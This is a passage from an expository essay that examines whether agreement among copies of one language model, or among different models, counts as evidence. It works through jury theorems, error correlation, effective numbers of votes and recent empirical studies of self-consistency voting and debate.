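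Asking again in the same context is thus a lenient test. Clearing the context makes it stricter, but the program can then no longer ask copy C in particular. Without the exchange in its context, C is the same model with the same prompt as A and B. What a developer can repeat is the whole procedure. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, a proposal for keeping auditable records of AI reasoning, define a score for this:

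CR = 1 − Pr( V^π ≠ V )

V is the original verdict, and V^π is the verdict after a change π that shouldn't matter, such as a different speaking order, different role labels or new random draws. If 8 of 10 reruns of the lamp debate end on 11, as the original did, the score is 0.8. A low score means that the consensus depended on these incidental details. A high score is harder to interpret when the debaters are copies of one model, because a model that nearly always misreads a question will produce the same wrong verdict every time.

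### One answer, different reasons

Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give a medical example of agents offering mismatched reasons for the same answer. Three agents correctly recommend atropine for a patient whose heart is beating too slowly, but their explanations of how it works are incompatible. In one, the drug stimulates the heart's adrenaline receptors; in another, it blocks the receptors that slow the heart; and in the third, it prevents the breakdown of a chemical messenger. Only the second explanation is correct.

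To measure such mismatches, Wang and Yang split each copy's response into steps and compared every step with the steps of another copy that gave the same answer:

align(r, s) = −1 if P(contradiction) > τ, otherwise cos(e_r, e_s)

Here r and s are the two steps, and τ is the threshold for counting a contradiction. A small language model estimates the probability that the steps contradict each other. If the estimate is below τ, the score is the similarity between e_r and e_s, the lists of numbers that represent each step's meaning. The score for the pair of copies is the average of each step's best match score, taken over both copies' steps.

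Wang and Yang ran three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on about 500 questions from each of two medical tests, MedQA and MedThink-Bench. After one exchange, contradictory matches fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on MedQA and from 14.4% to 5.4% on MedThink-Bench. But the similarity of the copies' reasoning also fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.787 on MedQA and from 0.801 to 0.769 on MedThink-Bench. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion, because the copies contradict each other less without reasoning more alike. Accuracy did not change significantly on either test.

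The finding is weaker than its name suggests. The measure covers only questions on which at least two copies agree, and exchanging answers raised the share of MedQA questions without a majority from 0.4% to 15.2%. These excluded questions were mostly harder ones, so their removal may explain part of the fall in contradictions. When Wang and Yang counted every excluded question as wholly contradictory, the contradiction rate was 18.2% after debate, compared with 10.8% among copies that had never exchanged answers. The drop in their combined score was also too small on MedQA to distinguish from chance, though it was clearer on MedThink-Bench, where the questions leave more room for different reasoning.

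Conflicts like the atropine case seem to be uncommon too. For each test, Wang and Yang examined the 50 lowest-scoring cases in which the copies still reached the right answer. Conflicting facts accounted for two cases on MedQA and one on MedThink-Bench. In 23 MedQA cases and 18 MedThink-Bench cases, the copies reasoned differently without contradicting each other. Wang and Yang class these differences in reasoning as severe failures, but reaching the same answer by different routes could equally be a reason to trust it.

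Wawer and Chudziak (2026) take the more favourable view in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*. They gave five copies of one model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and asked them whether to remove each of 600 online comments. They compared the results with human raters' level of disagreement about the same comments, measured from 0 to 1.

| Copies' verdicts | Copies' reasoning | Comments | Average human disagreement |
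|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 118 | 0.351 |
| Same | Similar | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Different | 382 | 0.751 |
| Different | Similar | 76 | 0.782 |

Human raters disagreed least about comments on which the copies reached the same verdict by different reasoning. Wawer and Chudziak take such agreement as a sign of robustness. It may instead mean that the comments were easy to judge, since a plainly hateful or harmless comment will get the same verdict from almost any perspective. The comparison group has only 24 comments, and agreement among human raters doesn't prove them right.

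Different reasons can strengthen or weaken an agreement, depending mainly on whether they are compatible. Copy A's calculation from gaps and copy B's from positions can both be right, and an error in one would probably not recur in the other. If reasons are incompatible, at most one of them is sound. Three copies with such reasons can still name the right drug, because the model may have learned directly that doctors give atropine for a slow heartbeat and produced the explanations afterwards. Chang and Chang cite studies in which models' written reasoning did not match what had determined their answers. When the explanations come afterwards, the agreement is only as reliable as the learned association, however many explanations the copies give.

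Matching reasons also deserve some suspicion, at least after an exchange. Wang and Yang devised a stricter format in which each copy had to name the medical fact behind every claim and state whether it accepted the others' claims. The similarity of the copies' reasoning on MedQA rose to 0.912, but their accuracy did not improve. It was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate, a difference that could be due to chance. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Deliberative Illusion* that agents also lose facts as they deliberate, and that their viewpoints become more uniform.

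### What would make the exchange a debate

Chang and Chang argue that an exchange helps evaluate a claim only if it meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the standard procedure with copies, using Chang and Chang's scoring.

| Condition | Requirement | Debate among copies |
|---|---|---|
| Role separation | The proponent and the critic work in separate contexts | Met |
| Objective opposition | The critic's aim is to find faults, not to agree | Partly met |
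| Epistemic diversity | The parties start with different assumptions or weigh evidence differently | Not met |
| External adjudication | Something outside the parties, such as a judge or a formal checker, settles the verdict | Not met |

Each copy has its own context, as role separation requires. Giving the system partial credit for opposition seems generous, because no copy has the job of criticising. Qian's forced challenges come closer to meeting the opposition condition, but they rarely changed an answer. The verdict is based on a count of the copies' own answers, so nothing outside the panel decides it.

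On epistemic diversity, Chang and Chang draw on a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. If two people start with the same probabilities and their current estimates become common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Chang and Chang infer that agreement among parties with the same starting point is "preordained and uninformative", though they acknowledge that applying the theorem to language models is an assumption. "Uninformative" is too strong for Aumann's case, because people with different evidence can learn from each other while reaching agreement. The word fits copies with the same prompt better, because they have no separate evidence to pool. To change that, Qian recommends giving each member different information, environments or tools, though this is still untested.

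Chang and Chang's scoring is not entirely consistent. They give plain majority voting partial credit for epistemic diversity but give debate among copies no credit, although both use a single model. They also rate systems from their own research programme highly, and they report no experiment testing the four conditions.

The conditions would exclude too much if they were used to define the word "debate". Members of a parliament debate a bill and then vote on it themselves, with no outside judge. Students in a debating contest may all have read the same briefing and privately hold the same opinion. In both cases, though, people argue for opposed sides, which is what multi-agent debate most obviously lacks, so "exchange and revision" would describe it better.

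The other two conditions affect how strong the outcome is as evidence. Chang and Chang say judged debate meets all four. But if self-play trains one model to argue both sides, the debaters still start from the same assumptions, and an error they share may never reach the judge.

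## When a second agreeing answer adds evidence

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that a report in it is true. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who tries to confirm a memory of a train timetable by calling up a mental picture of it. If nothing can test the picture, it cannot confirm the memory. Wittgenstein's reason, quoted in *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*, is that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

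A second run of a language model can expose an unlucky random draw, but it is much less likely to expose something the model learned wrongly. Similarly, if a smudge in a newspaper makes a 3 look like an 8, another copy will show the right digit, but a reporter's mistake appears in every copy.

Copies given the same prompt are most like one doctor who is asked the same question five times and forgets each answer before giving the next. Repeating the question can rule out a slip of the tongue. Five doctors from one medical school, reading the same chart, can also correct each other's careless mistakes, but if the school taught an outdated rule, all five may apply it. Five doctors who examine the patient separately, each with their own tests, would agree on a wrong answer only by coincidence. Even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, something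 unusual in the patient's body could make every test unreliable.

### What a further report has to do

A further agreeing report counts as evidence to the extent that it would probably have differed had the claim been false. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a study of how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, put this in terms of probability. Suppose X believes a claim H, and a listener then learns that Y believes it too. The listener should multiply the odds in favour of H by

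L = P( Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true ) / P( Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false )

If the odds were 3 to 1 and L is 2, they become 6 to 1, and the probability of H rises from 75% to 86%. If L is 1, Y's agreement leaves the odds unchanged. L is 1 when Y repeats whatever X believes, since both probabilities are then 100%. It is also 1 when Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

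### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. An odd number n of voters choose between two options, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(majority right) = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k)

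where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. This probability rises with n and approaches 100%. For voters who are each right 62% of the time, it is about 72% with five voters and 99% with a hundred and one.

Voters are independent here if learning whether one was right doesn't change the probability that another was. Voters who never speak to each other may still not be independent, because they may have the same evidence, concepts and training. If one of them is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that even heat or noise in the room can affect them all.

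Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a theorem that instead assumes votes are independent only once the facts that influence everyone are fixed. In some cases those facts help voters, and in others they mislead them so badly that each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If helpful cases outnumber equally misleading ones, a larger group is still more accurate, but its accuracy no longer approaches 100%. The limit is the share of cases in which the facts favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side.

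### Independent draws, correlated errors

Copies of a language model fit this revised theorem better than people do. Copies with the same prompt differ only in their random draws until they exchange text, so each one draws its answer to a question independently from the same distribution. Someone who knew that distribution would learn nothing about the second copy's answer from seeing the first's.

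Users don't know the distribution, though, and it changes from question to question. A wrong answer from one copy suggests that the model tends to get that question wrong, which makes an error by the next copy more likely. Errors therefore correlate across questions even though the draws are independent on each question. Running one question a thousand times and finding no pattern in the sequence of answers would confirm that the draws are independent, but it wouldn't show how often copies fail on the same questions.

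As a panel grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the probability that the model gives it. Majority voting therefore returns the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. With more than two possible answers, a large panel will choose the right one if it is more likely than each wrong one, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to List and Goodin. Suppose the model in the lamp example gives the correct answer, 11, with probability 40%, 10 with 35% and 9 with 25%. A large panel would return 11, although most copies would be wrong. If the probabilities were 40% for 11 and 45% for 10, a large panel would return 10, and adding copies would make that error more likely.

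A single chain of reasoning may not reach the model's most likely answer, because many chains can end in the same answer and a vote in effect adds up their probabilities. This is how voting could improve on single chains in Wang and colleagues' experiments without any new source of knowledge.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers questions with two options. On 70% of the questions, each copy is right with probability 0.8. The other 30% are trick questions, on which each copy is right with probability 0.2. Users can't tell which ones are the trick questions.

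One copy is right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. A majority of five copies is right on 94.2% of the ordinary questions but only 5.8% of the trick ones, or 67.7% overall. With more copies, the vote gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every trick question wrong, so its overall accuracy never passes 70%. Five independent voters with the same 62% accuracy would score 71.7%, and their score would approach 100% as more were added.

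The difference is larger when the panel is unanimous. The table shows the probability that a unanimous answer is right.

| Members, all in agreement | Copies | Independent voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 81.3% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 92.0% |

A second agreeing copy raises the chance that the answer is right by almost six percentage points, but a fifth adds almost nothing. Once four copies have agreed, the fifth joins them 79.9% of the time if they are right and 79.5% of the time if they are wrong, which makes it very nearly one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors. A user who treated the five copies as independent voters would be 92% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. All five copies give the same wrong answer on 9.9% of questions, compared with 0.8% for independent voters.

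Most of the loss in accuracy comes from questions on which the model strongly favors a wrong answer. If the copies instead guessed on the difficult 30%, each with a 0.5 probability of being right, a large panel's accuracy would approach 85%, and when five copies all agreed, they would be right 96% of the time.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far panel members fail on the same questions. For two members with the same accuracy p, it is

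ρ = ( P(both wrong) − (1−p)² ) / ( p(1−p) )

In the example, two copies are both wrong on 22% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 14.4%. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is therefore about 0.32, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the copies always fail together.

Correlation makes a panel's result less steady. Count each right vote as 1 and each wrong vote as 0. Among n members, the share of right votes varies from question to question, with variance p(1−p)(1+(n−1)ρ)/n. For m independent voters, the variance would be p(1−p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

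m = n / ( 1 + (n−1)ρ )

Five copies with a ρ of 0.32 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, ten about 2.6 and a hundred about 3.1. The value approaches 1/ρ, about 3.1 here, as n grows, so the first few copies provide most of the evidence a panel can give.

The effective number describes how much the share of right votes varies, and it is easy to overinterpret. A different model's copies might be right with probability 0.74 on 84% of questions and never right on the other 16%, perhaps because those touch on a widespread misconception. Its averages would almost match those of the model in the worked example, but its panels would behave very differently.

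| | Worked example | Model with a firm misconception |
|---|---|---|
| One copy right | 62% | 62% |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Effective votes of five copies | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Vote of five right | 68% | 74% |
| Limit for a very large panel | 70% | 84% |
| Five copies right when unanimous | 70% | 54% |

The vote of five copies with the misconception is more accurate than the vote of five independent voters of equal individual accuracy, which is right about 72% of the time. However, the copies' unanimous answers are less reliable than a single copy's answer usually is, because the copies always agree when the misconception applies. When they split four to one, the majority is right 96% of the time. A model's accuracy and ρ are enough to estimate how redundant its copies are, but not how far to trust a unanimous answer.

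### The dispute over dependent agreement

Philosophers have argued over whether agreement without independence adds any evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, making them "merely his clones". A newcomer who has heard the guru gains nothing by polling the followers, however many there are. Hearing a rumour from a fourth person also adds nothing if that person accepted it as uncritically as the other three.

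Goldman doesn't require complete independence, and describes two ways Y's agreement can add evidence. Y might reach the belief without X's help, as a separate eyewitness would. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X had overlooked, and accept the claim only after finding that those objections fail. Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly, who take opposite sides on how people should respond to disagreement, both accept that opinions need some independence to add weight.

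Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle and offers a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, explains the main idea as "meta-expertise", the ability to recognise experts. Suppose most climate scientists accept a finding because they trust the few colleagues who established it. Their choice of whom to trust draws on knowledge that a layperson lacks, so it gives the layperson a reason to believe the finding, even if they didn't repeat the work themselves.

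Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that we don't need a general rule that dependent opinions don't count, because what matters is how a person depends on a source. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her objection with a logic exam on which Chad copies Beth's answer. Chad's agreement adds some support if he checks the answer first, or at least considers whether Beth is good at logic. It adds none if he copies blindly, but Lackey attributes this to his irrational way of forming beliefs.

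Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies and everybody is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the way they strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that they always apply correctly. They all look at one bird and declare it male. An observer who knows about the method should be 90% confident that the bird is male, just as if only one person had judged it. Barnett's test is whether the observer could have predicted the agreement in advance, because agreement that was certain to happen whatever the truth adds no evidence.

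This also answers much of Coady's case. Seeing Chad copy Beth gives an observer evidence only by showing that Chad considers her reliable, so it adds nothing if the observer already knows that. Agreement can also be unpredictable without adding evidence. Barnett imagines Chad rolling a die, reversing Beth's answer on a six and copying it otherwise. Nobody could be sure that the two would agree, but an observer who sees them agree learns only that the die didn't land on six.

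Copies that have not read each other's answers most resemble the people who watch the strut. At a temperature near zero, with identical prompts, their agreement is predictable and so adds no evidence beyond the first answer. At higher temperatures, they are like people who sometimes misapply the method. A second copy then partly protects against misapplication, but not against a fault in the method itself. In the worked example, this protection raises confidence from 62% towards 70%.

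In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "independence", deciding autonomously and having different perspectives. Copies that have not exchanged text are fully autonomous in that none influences another, but when given the same prompt, their perspectives hardly differ.

Lackey's point about checking matters more once a copy reads another's answer. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad corrects half of her mistakes and never changes a right answer. When they agree, they are right 91% of the time, compared with 83% for Beth alone and the 96% that Barnett calculates for two independent people of her ability. A copy checking another copy's work may catch far fewer than half of its mistakes, because both have the same weights. Reading the other answer can also make a copy less likely to form its own.

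### When the pattern of agreement is itself evidence

Agreement can be stronger evidence when panel members have complementary strengths than when they are independent. Barnett describes two people who are each right five times in six but never wrong on the same question, so when they agree, they are certain to be right. How to combine two experts' opinions therefore depends on what one believes about how they are related, as Weatherson (2021) also argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion*. Knowing that relationship can sometimes be more informative than knowing the votes.

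Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, worked this out for language models that act as judges and give yes-or-no verdicts, for instance on whether a comment is toxic. Physicists developed Ising models to describe how atoms in a magnet align with their neighbours. Here the atoms are judges:

P( J | Y = y ) ∝ exp( Σ_j h_j J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk J_j J_k )

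The correct verdict is y, and judge j's vote is J_j, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Judge j's leaning towards yes is given by h_j, and the tendency of judges j and k to vote yes together by W_jk. Both may depend on y. If only h_j does, the best rule is a weighted vote. If W_jk does too, the best rule must also account for which judges agree.

In an example from a conference poster by Balasubramanian and colleagues, two of three judges tend to agree when the correct verdict is no and disagree when it is yes. The invented probabilities below show how this can make the majority verdict wrong.

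| Votes of the two linked judges | If the correct verdict is yes | If the correct verdict is no |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 20% | 40% |
| One yes, one no | 80% | 10% |
| Both no | 0% | 50% |

Each of the two judges is better than chance, voting correctly 60% of the time when the verdict should be yes and 55% when it should be no. But they vote yes together twice as often when the correct verdict is no as when it is yes. If the two verdicts are equally likely beforehand, no is therefore more likely to be correct when both judges vote yes. Even if the third judge votes no, yes still wins two to one.

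Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the effect need not fade as panels grow. In their most extreme case, each judge alone does no better than chance. When the correct verdict is no, the votes scatter, and when it is yes, most of the judges vote the same way, whichever way that is. The size of the majority, regardless of its direction, therefore becomes an almost perfect guide to the correct verdict as the panel grows, while a method that assumes independence extracts no information from the votes. In a second theorem, every judge is better than chance, yet methods that assume independence still get a fixed share of questions wrong as the panel grows, because the judges sometimes make the same mistake together.

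These proofs assume that the person combining the votes knows the exact pattern of dependence, and that the pattern differs according to the correct verdict. In practice, a program has to estimate this pattern. Balasubramanian and colleagues did so from the votes, without correct labels, using six models from four developers at temperature zero. Their most flexible method was right on 90% of items when judging whether passages answered a question, compared with 80% for a plain majority. On toxic comments the figures were 79% and 69%, and on the accuracy of summaries 68% and 60%. Since all six judges were different models, the results don't show how much the method would gain from copies of one model.

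Copies given the same prompt are interchangeable, so no copy's vote deserves more weight than another's, and only the number of votes for each option can matter. That number can still be informative. For the model with a firm misconception, a developer who knew the pattern would send unanimous answers for review and accept four-to-one majorities. In the worked example, the vote count doesn't help. If yes and no are correct equally often, an ordinary question whose answer is yes and a trick question whose answer is no both draw, on average, four yes votes from five copies. Even someone who knew every probability in the example could not tell the two apart from the votes, or exceed 70% accuracy without a source that fails on different questions.

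## How often copies and different models make the same mistakes

The worked examples so far used invented probabilities, so measurements are needed to show how real panels compare. Several research teams have collected answers from runs that were never shown each other's text, so any agreement among the runs comes from what they have in common rather than from imitation.

### Copies of one model

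Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, put questions with two possible answers to five open models of very different sizes. The questions covered facts (a set called BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense), 35 items from a very hard exam called Humanity's Last Exam, and events that happened after the models' training data ended. For each question they drew 25 samples per model at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 more at 1.0. They combined the answers in five ways:

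- a plain majority vote
- the single answer with the highest stated confidence
- a vote weighted by stated confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular each run predicted its answer would be
- the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that wins more votes than the runs predicted

No method consistently beat a single sample. On the forecasts, every method did about as well as a coin toss. On the exam, single samples were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far below chance. The exam's makers had kept questions that leading models failed, so models tend to give the wrong answer on most of the yes-or-no questions, and taking a vote makes that answer more likely.

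The experiment found no consistent gain from voting, which is a weaker finding than no gain at all. On BoolQ, the majority vote raised one model from 74% to 80% and another from 75% to 77%, and left the other three unchanged. With 100 questions, each vote's score has a margin of error of eight points or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. On the common-sense questions, voting lowered the scores of three of the four models tested by 23 to 24 points each. Such similar falls are odd and may reflect a problem in the scoring.

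In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer. That answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The table gives results for GPQA.

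| Model | Sets of 50 with at least 80% agreement | Wrong majority answers among those sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but its votes were right on 48% of all sets, compared with 52% for mini on the same questions. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the vote was right 52% of the time, only slightly more often than its overall 48%. On 28% of the questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, even though their prompts differed. A few of these cases may be due to errors in the answer key, since Ding found some items that look ambiguous or mislabelled.

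GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind current models. Ding also ran a small check on newer models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers.

Ding's data also let other researchers ask why copies agree on wrong answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated which wrong answers a model preferred on each question, using some sets of samples, and then simulated independent draws with those preferences. Their main measure reduces to

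φ = E( α in simulated sets | vote wrong ) / E( α in real sets | vote wrong )

where α is the winning answer's share of the votes. If φ is 1, independent draws from a fixed set of preferences account for all the agreement. It was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the students' different prompts, which would shift the model's preferences from one set to the next. When Zhang and colleagues sampled five open models themselves with a fixed procedure, φ was close to 1 for every model on both tests. This fits the earlier account of copies as independent draws from one distribution. The analysis does not show why a model prefers particular wrong answers.

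### Why voting helps on some tasks

Wang and colleagues' gain of almost 18 points on GSM8K seems hard to reconcile with these results. Much of the difference depends on whether wrong answers vary, as Wang and colleagues supposed they do. A mistake in a word problem can lead to many different numbers, while on a true-or-false question every copy that errs gives the same wrong answer. In this respect two-option questions are the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable because vote shares are easy to define.

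Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took votes among five samples on the American law school admission test.

| Task | Possible answers | Model | One sample | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Any number | PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Four options | Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% |
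| GPQA Diamond | Four options | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| BoolQ | True or false | GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| LSAT | Five options | GPT-5 | 97.4% | 97.4% |

The models in the table differ greatly in ability, so the number of options can't explain everything. GPT-5 had almost nothing left to gain from voting. It gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of the 77 questions, including the few it got wrong. On a larger set of 1,037 LSAT questions, voting corrected 18 of its answers and made no correct answer wrong.

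Bahuguna found that voting lowered Qwen's accuracy on 57% of the GPQA questions and Llama's on 66%, even though both averages rose. A large vote returns the model's most likely answer. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time but a particular wrong answer more often, voting lowers its accuracy on that question by nearly 30 points. If it gives the right answer 45% of the time and every other answer less often, voting raises its accuracy by nearly 55 points. The average can therefore rise even when accuracy falls on most questions, if the gains are large enough.

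Copies of a model can repeat the same wrong answer even when the question is open-ended. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 200 samples on each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and did the same for AIME. Where the most frequent answer was wrong, it accounted for 65% to 87% of all wrong responses on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME. Voting can still help on MATH because the most frequent answer was wrong on only 4% to 26% of problems, depending on the model.

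Samples can also vary too much for a vote to be reliable. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), five samples from a small Qwen model produced 3.8 different answers on average. In at least 80% of the cases where voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. When the model is mostly guessing, five samples are too few to identify its most likely answer reliably.

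*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that when GPT-OSS-20B checked altered mathematical solutions, its score on one task fell from 76% to 32% with voting. Voting alone can't cause a fall that large. When a vote is wrong, at most half the samples are right, so a model whose votes are right 32% of the time has samples that are right at most 66% of the time on average, which is less than the 76% it scored without voting. Something else must have differed, perhaps how the model produced the single answer.

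### Panels of different models

Mixed panels should do better if models from different companies make different mistakes. Two models can share mistakes by failing on the same questions or by choosing the same wrong answer when they fail.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They compared every pair among 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, by two points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second.

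More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues conclude that newer models may be converging. Faulty questions could explain part of the pattern. As models improve, these questions make up a larger share of their "wrong" answers, and two good models will naturally agree on an answer that the key wrongly rejects.

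*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models fail on the same questions. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39. By the formula for effective votes, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 pairs and wrong on 51. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong on the same pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

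Kohli counts a verdict as an error if it differs from the majority of 100 human labels. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings that the models happen to share. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

These panels beat their average member but rarely their best one. Kohli's judges had an average accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 71.8% for the best judge and 72.0% for the vote. On two other sets of sentence questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested panels of three models drawn from a pool of 20 to 30. The vote beat the best member in 10% of the panels on one benchmark, 5% on a second and under 1% on a third.

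Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found the same pattern with 15 models and 305 four-option questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Their claim that majority voting "does not help" is too strong. The vote beat the models' average of about 74.6% by almost ten points and would have ranked fifth, so it would have been a good choice for a lawyer who didn't know which model was best.

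They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the collective "knows" the answer. This is very weak evidence, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But the measure produces much of this correlation. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so every model's error contains the same outcome. Three forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing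 any misconception. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier research calculated errors in the same way.

### Agreement where no answer is right

Models might agree on wrong answers because they were trained on the same mistaken claims. To test whether they also agree when there is no correct answer, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told the models to choose A, B, C or D for each one.

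They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = ( p_o − p_e ) / ( 1 − p_e )

Here p_o is how often two models choose the same letter, and p_e is how often they would if each kept its overall letter preferences but chose without regard to the string. Several pairs had a kappa clearly above zero, the highest about 0.35. If both models used the four letters equally often, they would match 25% of the time by chance, and 51% of the time with a kappa of 0.35. The pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1.

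A shared preference for one letter can't explain this agreement, because p_e already allows for it. The models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to biases built into the models rather than shared knowledge. The test shows that shared factual beliefs aren't the only source of agreement, but shared training data could still have taught the models the same habits, such as choosing B when the string contains a B. The test doesn't measure how much these habits matter on real questions, where the content usually gives a model much stronger reasons to prefer one option.

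### What makes runs err differently

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more varied answers from copies, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that going from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the leading answer in only 2.9% of cases. This is because sampling divides every token's score by the same temperature, which changes how far apart the probabilities are but not their order. If the answer is a single token, a large enough panel will therefore choose the same one at any temperature above zero. Temperature can change the leading answer when the model reasons first, because different early steps can lead to different conclusions, but it adds no information that the model lacks.

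Kohli tried several other changes on the panel of nine judges.

| Change | Effective votes | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 0) | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Reworded prompt | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Labels listed in reverse order | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 1.94 | 69.2% |

None of these changes made the judges more independent, and written reasoning made them less so. Kohli applied each change to all nine judges at once, so the results show that the correlation doesn't depend on one particular prompt. They don't show what would happen if each judge had a different prompt. The harm from written reasoning may be specific to the task. In Ding's experiment, telling GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the accuracy of single samples on GPQA by about seven points.

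Ding came closer to testing varied prompts by shuffling the answer options on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across the original order and two shuffled ones on 56% of the questions, and mini's on only 35%. Some of the agreement among copies therefore came from an option's position on the list. Giving each copy a different order would reveal this with almost no extra work, though Ding didn't measure whether a vote across orders is more accurate.

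Assigning roles can make copies disagree. Wawer and Chudziak's five copies, each given its own priorities, all gave the same verdict on only 142 of 600 comments. But copies can disagree without any of them getting closer to the truth, and those comments had no agreed correct verdicts to check against. Du and colleagues saw a gain from assigning professions, but they tested this in a debate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of roles on first answers. Kohli says personas might change the correlation but didn't test them.

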